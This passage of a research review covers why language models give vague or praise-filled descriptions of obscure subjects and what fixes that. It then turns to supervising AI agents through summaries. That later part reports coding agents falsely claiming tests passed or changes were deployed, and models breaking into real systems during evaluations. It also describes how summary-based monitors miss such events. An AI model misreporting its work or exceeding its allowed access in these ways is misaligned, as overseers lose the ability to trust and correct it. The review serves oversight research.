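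Gong and colleagues report that, after training, descriptions contained more information at the same level of precision. But their measure of information counts every claim, correct or not, and they didn't compare famous people with obscure ones. A user setting still makes sense, because a historian looking for leads may want doubtful claims that a casual reader doesn't.

### The same gain in precision, with and without lost facts

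Two methods can reach similar precision and have opposite effects on the number of correct facts. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), Srey, Lucas and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to judge Hindi statements more like their English translations. One version copied all the probabilities in the English judgment, while the other copied only the difference that indicates whether a statement is true. They tested both on biographies of 50 people.

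The table compares their results with those of the other studies that allow an estimate of correct claims. The models and tests differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Training | Precision | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, precision and relevance | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 |
| Li and colleagues, truth only | 43.5% → 72.4% | 21 → 12 |
| Li and colleagues, with checklist | 43.5% → 55.2% | 21 → 22 |
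| *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, probe | 29.6% → 76.6% | 19 → 8 |
| Srey and colleagues, all probabilities | 27.5% → 32.4% | 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Srey and colleagues, truth difference only | 27.5% → 32.9% | 3.2 → 3.6 |

The methods that raised precision the most also lost the most correct claims. Those that rewarded relevance or coverage as well raised precision less but kept their correct claims. None of these studies counted how often the descriptions used praise or how many of the remaining claims were distinctive.

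### When a less specific answer is better

Sometimes a model should be less specific. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils was born. Its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. Only the year was right, so the best answer would have been "1958".

Ordinary tests would mark that answer wrong because it doesn't match the full date. Yona and colleagues therefore made a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the set accepts Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. An answer is accurate if it matches any level, and it gets a separate score for informativeness:

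informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))

where i is 1 for the most specific level, 2 for the next, and so on. A larger λ lowers the value of general answers.

They also proposed a way to find the right level of detail. The model answers the same question several times with random sampling, and a language model then summarizes what the answers have in common. If they share nothing useful, it outputs "I don't know".

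With ordinary decoding, Google's PaLM 2-M answered 50% of the questions incorrectly and gave a correct but less specific answer to about 5%. The new method reduced errors to between 35% and 37%, about the same as telling the model to admit when it didn't know. But with the new method, the model gave correct but less specific answers to about 20% of the questions and declined about 7%. When told to admit ignorance, it declined about 20%.

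As subjects' page views fell, the larger PaLM 2 model's accuracy on exact answers dropped steeply, but with the new method its accuracy leveled off when answers counted as correct at any level of detail. The model could often give a correct but less specific answer about an obscure person when it couldn't give the exact fact. Some of these answers may be guesses, since a Russian-sounding name makes "Russia" much easier to guess than the city.

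Whether to give the general answer depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a correct full date is worth 1 point, a correct year is worth 0.4, and a wrong answer costs 1. A model that is certain of the year should give a full date only if its chance p of being right satisfies

p − (1 − p) > 0.4

or p > 70%. If errors cost nothing, the threshold falls to 40%. Someone planning a birthday card and someone writing a history of Bils's generation would reasonably set different values.

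### General answers and empty praise

Generic praise is less informative than a cautiously vague fact, though the two can look alike. "1958" is less specific than a full date but still rules out every other year, while "He left an enduring legacy" rules out almost nothing and can hide that the model doesn't know what the person did.

Yona and colleagues have a test that helps to separate the two. They call an answer trivial if someone could produce it from the question with the name removed. "Earth" is a trivial answer to the question of where someone was born. If a user asks about a railway engineer, "he made significant contributions to engineering" is also trivial, because someone could write it without knowing anything about that engineer. "He designed a device for joining wagons" isn't trivial, even without the patent date or the name of the device.

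A useful general answer should pass this test and be as specific as the model's knowledge allows. If the model lacks reliable information about what Hennock invented, it could write that he was an English railway engineer of the late nineteenth century and that it can't reliably describe his inventions. That description is short and contains little that is unique to him, but the reader can see what is missing.

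Yona and colleagues' sampling method could favor generic praise if someone applied it to whole biographies without this test. Ten biographies of Hennock might name ten different inventions but all call him a pioneer, so they would have the praise in common.

Training could use the same distinction. Cohen and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that were both correct and informative, and report that both qualities improved. For descriptions of obscure people, a reward could give full credit for a correct specific detail, partial credit for a correct general statement, and none for a statement that could describe almost anyone. This would reward a model for giving only the year, such as "1958", when it can't give the exact date, but not for writing about an enduring legacy.

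## Which other changes to training bring rare facts back?

A reward can only strengthen answers that a model already gives sometimes. If the model never stored the name of an engineer's invention, it needs better training data. If it stored the name but can't recall it, thinking before it answers may be enough. If it can name the invention but nearly always writes a stock phrase instead, developers need to restore the variety that post-training removed. Methods exist for each of these problems, but researchers have mostly tested them on short questions rather than descriptions.

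### Rewriting rare documents

Repeating a rare document during training helps a model learn it, but the benefit soon ends. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repetition helped up to about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and its performance fell sharply. A better method is to have a language model rewrite the document in many forms, then train on the rewrites.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried this with 265 little-known articles and short books. GPT-4 answered only 51% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly from memory, compared with 86% when it had the text. The researchers had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each document, then explain how pairs and triplets of them relate. This turned 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million.

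Training on the new text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse. With simple rephrasing, accuracy rose much more slowly as the amount of text grew.

The same study comes closest to testing descriptions. Yang and colleagues gave models only a document's title and author and asked for a summary from memory. GPT-4 then counted the false claims and the true claims that mattered to the document's main message. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original documents mostly added false claims, while the model trained on the rewrites added many more true claims that mattered and only a few false ones. However, GPT-4 might not have counted an odd but distinctive detail as important, and the researchers didn't measure praise.

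Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had the model generate strategies for studying each document, such as putting the events on a timeline, writing a quiz or drawing an analogy. The model then applied each strategy to produce training text. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers were in Wikipedia.

| Training text | Correct answers |
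|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4% |
| Wikipedia documents, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The last three methods each used about 4 billion words of generated text. The generated questions covered slightly more of the test answers than Active Reading did, so coverage doesn't explain Active Reading's higher score. Lin and colleagues think it works better because its text is more varied. The model trained with Active Reading scored about the same as the original model did with the right document in the prompt (65.9%), but a larger model with the document reached 90.6%.

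The documents in this test were about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When the researchers used up to 16 times as many, accuracy fell substantially, and they had to raise the learning rate and mix in much more ordinary training text to recover it. Some of the weaker versions gave plausible wrong answers. When asked who won a particular award in 2010, one answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year.

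Lin and colleagues then applied the method to all six million articles. The model's accuracy on the full SimpleQA question set rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. It outperformed a Llama model fifty times larger, but still got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong.

Yandex, the Russian technology company, also found that the gains shrink in larger training runs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that adding rewrites and questions to repeated encyclopedia pages raised a test score from 59.5% to 66.4% in a small experiment. Longer runs on a much larger collection of text didn't show the expected gains, probably because each useful fact made up a smaller share of the text. Yandex then rewrote about 30% of its factual web documents, which, together with other improvements to the data, raised the score on another test by about 5 percentage points.

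When Yandex's developers searched the web for pages that would help with their test questions, they found that many were missing from their training data. They had never collected 41% of the pages, and their filters had discarded another 24%. If an engineer appears only in a museum newsletter, keeping that newsletter in the training data may matter more than how many times a model rewrites it.

Rewriting could also add praise. One of Yandex's examples starts with the statement that Saint Petersburg remained Russia's capital until 1918, and the rewrite calls the city "the heart and capital of the country". If the only source about a resort is its brochure, a model trained on a hundred rewrites of that brochure will presumably learn its compliments as thoroughly as its facts.

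### Thinking before answering

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovers many stored facts, especially about obscure subjects. To find out why, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (*Thinking to Recall*, 2026) sampled up to 100 answers to each question from models that can answer with thinking on or off. With thinking on, the models were considerably more likely to get at least one answer right, so thinking seems to recover facts that repeated attempts without it tend to miss.

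Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation, because a model does more calculation when it generates more tokens, even if the tokens mean nothing. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the harder of their two tests was 20.6% without thinking and 26.2% with the repeated sentence. Writing the sentence only once helped less, and on that test the benefit of repeating it declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

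The rest seems to come from what the researchers call factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without thinking, but when allowed to think, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. The researchers then extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with thinking turned off. The first nine kings were enough for it to name the tenth. Across both tests, real facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

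A model might therefore describe an engineer better if it first listed what it knew about his employer, his town and the machines of his time. The study used only short questions, so it doesn't show whether this works.

Answers were wrong more often when the thinking contained false facts. On the harder test, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the easier test, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

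This doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers. When Zhao and colleagues planted a false fact at the start of a biography, the rest was about as accurate as it was without one. The false facts may partly be a sign that an attempt was already going badly.

Intermediate facts are useful for choosing between attempts. Gekhman and colleagues calculated that keeping only attempts whose intermediate facts a search-based checker had confirmed would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the harder test and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the easier one. They suggest that developers could reward correct intermediate facts during training.

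In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning on trivia questions to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to recall facts. They rewarded only its final answers. An exact answer scored 1 point, a longer answer containing the right one scored 0.5, and any other answer scored 0, with a small penalty for bad formatting.

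The model's score on trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, which has much more obscure questions, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, and that increase wasn't statistically significant. This seems to conflict with the finding that thinking helps most with obscure subjects, but a model of this size may not have stored many of the SimpleQA facts.

It is also unclear what the model learned. Its thinking got only slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and in many of the cases it newly got right, it reached the answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt say it sometimes seems to guess more accurately. Their reward encourages guessing, since a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". A model trained this way might write more specific descriptions of obscure people but also invent more details.

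### Restoring lost variety

If post-training makes a model favor a few stock phrases, more training on human writing might reverse the change. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which it calls the collision probability:

C(p) = Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and 1/C is the number of equally likely answers that would match just as often. In the earlier toy model of the obscure engineer, which has three generic phrases and a hundred specifics, C is 0.035, equivalent to about 29 equally likely answers. If post-training raises the combined probability of the generic phrases to 95%, C rises to 0.30, equivalent to about three.

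The study fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After about 3,000 examples, every model's repetition was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could increase repetition. One model that had started close to the human level reached 2.2 times that level on one survey before it recovered.

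The models also moved closer to human variety when the researchers fine-tuned them on computer programs, even though two of the four had started out too varied. The study explains these results with a theorem:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

If a model's distribution q is close enough to the human distribution p, the variety of its answers must be close to the variety of people's answers, but this guarantee is weak when people's answers vary a lot. If the divergence is 0.01, C can still differ by 0.1, so a model imitating the 29-answer distribution could have the variety of only about seven answers.

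For descriptions, this remedy would naturally mean fine-tuning on human-written articles about obscure subjects. The model should then include specifics roughly as often as the writers did. But the facts in those articles may be new to the model, and the Yandex report cites earlier research in which intensive fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts made models invent more. An article about an unfamiliar engineer's patent can train a model to mention patents in similar articles without enabling it to recall any reliably.

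Developers can also reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve quality and variety together, with special tokens that steer the model toward different kinds of answers. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that users can control how varied its answers are. In mathematics and programming, models trained this way kept their variety during later reinforcement learning, while models prepared with standard fine-tuning lost it.

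In programming and mathematics, a reward can favor varied answers that are also right, because a program can be run and a mathematical answer compared with the solution. Claims about an obscure engineer often can't be checked this way. If the reward model can't distinguish the engineer's real inventions from false ones, ten false ones will earn the same bonus for variety as ten real ones.

### Why variety brings back false details too

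Suppose post-training has cut the combined probability of all specific details to 5%, and a remedy raises it back to 70% without changing their relative probabilities. The result depends on what the model learned in training.

| What the model knows | True specific, before → after | False specific, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0.05% → 0.7% | 4.95% → 69.3% |
| Partly learned fact | 0.6% → 8% | 4.4% → 62% |
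| Well-learned fact | 5% → 70% | 0% → 0% |

In each row, the chance of a true specific detail rises fourteenfold, and so does the chance of a false one. When the model knows nothing useful, it produces 99 false details for every true one, with or without the remedy. The remedy helps only if the model knows the fact or something else can filter out the errors.

Raising the temperature can be worse, because it also makes the probabilities of the specifics more equal. For the partly learned fact, the share of the model's specifics that are true falls from 11% at a temperature of 1 to about 3% at a temperature of 2.

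### Supplying a source

Retrieval, which means searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, can supply a fact without changing the model. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 39.5% to 60.4%, somewhat more than training on the rewritten documents did. Combining the two gave 62.6%. But the search covered only 265 documents and found the right one 99.6% of the time. Finding the right page about an obscure engineer on the open web is much harder, especially if he shares his name with someone famous.

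In Yandex's tests, a small model that could search also answered many more short factual questions than a larger model that couldn't. Irrelevant search results can make answers worse, though. After Yandex trained a model on questions about supplied documents, adding documents without the answer lowered its scores by 30–40%. Including irrelevant documents in the training examples reduced the drop to 10%.

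Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how retrieval affects the range of facts in longer answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics using 200 different prompts, extracted 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The most common claims about a topic were broad and general. Their measure of variety is

D = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. D is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. It averaged about 940 without retrieval and 1,600 with it. Even GPT-5, the most varied model, reached only 2,621, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 pages from a web search. Some of the gain from retrieval may come from the design, because the researchers deliberately varied the passages that the models received.

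Wright and colleagues didn't check whether the claims were true, and they excluded very obscure topics. Retrieval added more variety for countries whose topics had more varied search results. It would probably add less to a description of an engineer covered in two newspaper articles, but one of those articles might still mention his invention. Even then, the model might leave it out, because models given a source still drop some of its details.

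### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues' prompt asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, and it needs no training either. A user can also ask only for answers below a chosen probability, and lower limits produced more varied writing. The prompt may work because a model can often describe a range of answers that it can't sample from, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

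In one test, the researchers asked 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state. The method found more of the correct answers than an ordinary prompt did, and nearly all its answers were correct. But models know the names of the states. If a model doesn't know what an obscure engineer invented, asking it for five possible inventions may produce five wrong answers.

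The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, its coverage was 92.8% with the simple request and 77.6% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

A list of possible inventions could still help a historian who plans to check each one. The probabilities would help the historian decide which to check first, but only if they are reasonably accurate for obscure subjects, which these experiments didn't test.

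### How the remedies compare

None of these studies measured added praise, and neither did the work on retraining reward models against vagueness or on rewarding accuracy, detail and relevance. Blank cells in the table mark effects that the studies didn't measure.

| Remedy | Fault addressed | Effect on specifics | Effect on praise | Evidence on long-tail entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rewritten documents | Fact not stored | Many more correct answers, and more true claims in summaries from memory | | Gains on little-known articles and obscure Wikipedia facts |
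| Thinking before answering | Fact stored but not recalled | More correct answers | | Larger gains on less-viewed Wikipedia pages |
| Reinforcement learning for recall | Fact stored but not recalled | 9.9 points more on trivia | | No significant gain on obscure questions |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | Lost variety | | | |
| Rewards for variety | Lost variety | | | |
| Retrieval | Fact not stored or not recalled | More correct answers and more varied claims | | Gains on little-known articles |
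| Asking for several answers | Lost variety | More of the correct answers to easy questions | | |

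## What does this mean for people who supervise AI through summaries?

People who supervise AI systems often read a summary of what a system did instead of the full record, and a language model often writes that summary. If the model replaces an unusual detail with generic praise, the supervisor may approve a mistake. That detail can be very small, such as one unexpected recipient among dozens of routine emails or one payment of the wrong amount.

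We can only infer that the findings on obscure subjects apply to supervision through summaries, because a model that summarizes a record has the facts in its prompt. The closest results are that models overgeneralize when they summarize scientific papers, and that reward models often prefer vague answers that people reject. Neither result involved a record of an AI system's actions. A model might even be more likely to mention an unexpected recipient because the recipient is unusual.

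### Where summaries replace records

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by editing files, running commands or sending email. Software logs each action, and the agent writes a report for the user when it finishes. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. In a typical session, the agent took 59 actions and made four claims in its report.

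Developers could read the log instead, but they seldom do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers rarely watched their agents work and mostly skimmed the logs when they looked at them. They reviewed the finished code, and one read every line, but several treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.

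Outside auditors can be in a similar position. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its own models (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They state that they based their work solely on the company's internal report. Auditors who work this way can find weak arguments, but they can't find an incident that the report leaves out, whether a person or a model wrote the report.

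Companies also use summaries to watch for misuse by their customers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a two-layer system at Anthropic. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred. It then combines many of these summaries into a report, usually on one user's activity. The report can reveal misuse that no single interaction shows. For example, one request to click a button looks harmless, but thousands of them may come from someone defrauding advertisers.

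### What agents leave out of their reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched the claims in each report to actions in the log and found that the reports covered 9.4% of the actions on average. This figure mostly shows how short the reports are, because the method matched each claim to at most one action. A claim such as "updated all twelve files" would count as covering a single edit, and a report with four claims and a log of 59 actions could not score above 7%.

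The individual cases are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no push.

The reports also drifted toward the agent's original plan when the agent had departed from it. This is a problem because developers tend to trust the plan, and the plan and the report can match while both are wrong about what the agent did. However, the comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show which details were wrong.

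Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence in the log. They also found that, of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user objected, 69% overstated the agent's success. The share may be lower among false claims in general, since users probably notice failed work more easily than a wrong number.

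One agent reported "Done" after its changes had passed 225 tests, but it had sent them to the wrong place. Another sent out a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on an older version without the fix.

"Done" and "deployed and healthy" resemble generic praise because they are favorable and would fit thousands of sessions. They omit the destination and the version number. But Yang and colleagues didn't test whether agents write such statements more often when the details are unusual, so the resemblance may be superficial.

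### How a detail disappears between layers

Suppose an agent emails a contract to an address that the user never mentioned. The agent writes a report on the task, a second model summarizes the day's reports, and a third summarizes the month for a manager. If each layer keeps the address with probability 0.8, the manager sees it with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51%. To raise this to 80%, each layer would have to keep the address about 93% of the time.

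The calculation assumes that the layers are independent, so an address that survives one layer is no more likely than any other to survive the next. But the same model may write all three layers and make similar choices about what is important. In the extreme case, it would keep the same 80% of such addresses at every layer, and the probability of an address surviving all three would still be 80%.

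The repeated paraphrases of radiology reports by Belem and colleagues suggest that the truth is somewhere in between. The first of five rounds made 20% of the sentences more certain. If every round had independently done the same, the total would have reached 67%, but it was 40%. The comparison with summaries is loose, because a later paraphrase can undo a change in certainty, while a later summary can't restore an address that an earlier one dropped.

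Higher layers also have to leave out more. If the three layers keep the address with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, only 8% of such addresses reach the manager.

In Anthropic's system, staff compared the first-layer summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. These percentages include summaries with minor faults, so they don't show how often a given name or amount survived. Sumers and colleagues write that the second layer is harder to measure, although they found it highly reliable in practice.

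When a second-layer report looked suspicious, reviewers read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions. This is a good way to catch false alarms, but it does less to catch omissions, because users whose reports look harmless don't get the same check.

### When a summary works better than the full record

A summary can also make supervision more accurate. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 900 records of agents doing simulated office work, customer service and phone support. A small model, with 12 billion parameters, read each record once and wrote a chronological narrative of about 1,100 tokens. Its instructions were to include every action with its names, amounts and outcome, and to make no judgments.

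After writing the narrative, the same model saw a rule for the first time, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned, and used the narrative to rate how suspicious the agent's behavior was. For comparison, it also rated the behavior using the full records.

The researchers grouped the rules into eight sets. The narratives gave significantly better results on four sets and made no significant difference on the other four. They also used fewer tokens when there were several rules to check. For the longest records, eight separate checks took 45,000–50,000 tokens with a narrative, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 with the full record. A single check took slightly more tokens with a narrative.

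The table shows some of the results, including a further test on 159 records of agents operating a computer. The score is the chance that the model rates a rule-breaking record as more suspicious than one that follows the rule, so guessing would give 0.50.

| What the model checked for | Narrative | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Email to anyone the user hadn't mentioned | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Payments of more than $100 in total | 0.97 | 0.92 |
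| Forbidden customer-service actions, described in plain words | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Harmful actions by agents operating a computer | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The first row is the most relevant because a vague summary would lose a detail like an unexpected recipient. The narrative's score was even higher than the 0.63 from a larger model, with 31 billion parameters, that read the full record.

The narrative's advantage seems to come largely from picking out the relevant actions. When the small model listed those actions before judging the full record, its results no longer differed significantly from its results with the narrative. Adding the full record to the narrative made results worse on two of the rule sets. A long record evidently makes it harder for a small model to find the relevant actions, even though the record contains all of them.

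Other ways of shortening the record did worse. A general-purpose compression program, which shortens text without considering how it will be used, dropped facts needed for the checks. A second type of summary, with fixed sections instead of a narrative, sometimes merged actions. In one case it reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost an amount that a spending rule depended on.

Nagarajan and colleagues also examined 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The narratives kept that detail with the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the basic version of the fixed-section summary. Even the narratives therefore often lost the detail or separated it from the action, and their 71% is below the 80% in the layered example.

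The narratives failed when the evidence was in long tool outputs. Most of the text in the computer-use records was file contents and command results, which the narratives largely left out. They also did worse on rules about what a message said, such as a ban on sharing someone's private information. In the phone-support records, where customers could act too, the narratives often left out who had done what.

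Even the methods that did well missed many violations. On the rules that required combining several facts from the longest records, the small model with narratives caught 60% of violations when the researchers limited false alarms to about 10%. The larger model with full records caught 45%, and the small model with full records caught 6%.

### What people miss

A model checked the narratives in that study, but many supervisors are human. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

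In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could read its steps, its summaries and screenshots of the pages it visited. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

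In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements along with the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand.

| Summary | Judged wrong answers correctly | Judged right answers correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
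| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist with assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each kind of summary had its own three questions, which may explain some of the differences. The participants' explanations are still informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but sensible steps can still include a wrong price.

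For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the checklist with the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. They compared it with a standard display of the record. Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard one, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the standard one, a difference of two answers out of 48.

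The detailed results are more discouraging than these averages because they imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The links and checklists therefore didn't help them catch any more errors, and the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

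One possible reason is that the checklist repeated the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green check mark. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

### How to write a summary that a supervisor can use

A summary should keep each action together with its names, amounts and files. Nagarajan and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. When they removed the list of actions from one type of summary, its score on the rules fell from 0.90 to 0.69. Removing the overview, a general description of what the user wanted and what the agent did, made no difference. Their failed cases suggest that a summary should also include who took each action, what the user asked for, and the wording of important messages.

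If the log already records the details of each action, a simple script may do this better than a model. A script that listed every action with its details scored 0.96 on single-action rules in customer service, compared with 0.94 for the narratives. But it left out the user's messages and did no better than guessing on rules that combined several facts.

Summaries should leave out verdicts such as "all clean" or "successful". In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent wrote "All clean" after a program had checked 236 files for coding errors. The agent had filtered the program's output, and the line it kept showed only that the check had run. A later check found an error. If the agent had reported that line instead of a verdict, a developer could have seen how little it proved. The check marks in the user study also support leaving verdicts out, but nobody seems to have compared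 otherwise identical summaries with and without them.

It also helps if the summary lists what the agent assumed and what it couldn't find. Participants in the user studies praised the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. In the aquarium task, a note that the child's price was an estimate would have shown participants what to check.

Each claim in a summary should link to the part of the record that supports it. For a claim about an outcome, such as a fixed bug, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking to the action that verified it and marking the claim if no such action exists. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes similar summaries for people who review agents' code, though reviewers haven't yet tried them. These summaries would also show whether a test came from the project or the agent.

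The third user study shows that links alone may only make people more confident, so something also has to check the links. A model can do part of this work. Yang and colleagues built a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers only asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. But the program checks only what a report claims, so it can't catch a payment that the report leaves out.

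To find omissions, supervisors need to read some of the raw records, including those whose summaries look harmless. A modest random sample can show whether the summaries are generally reliable. If they leave out something important in 5% of cases, a sample of 60 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

Random samples are much less useful for finding rare events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, including six in which a model had broken into real organizations' systems. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a sample would have needed about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. For events this rare, an organization has to search every record for the specific problem.

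An organization can run such a search only if it keeps the raw records, because checking a summary can't recover a fact that is missing from it. It also has to know where all the records are. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic's first review missed a separate batch of runs. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, and it disclosed a fourth break-in.
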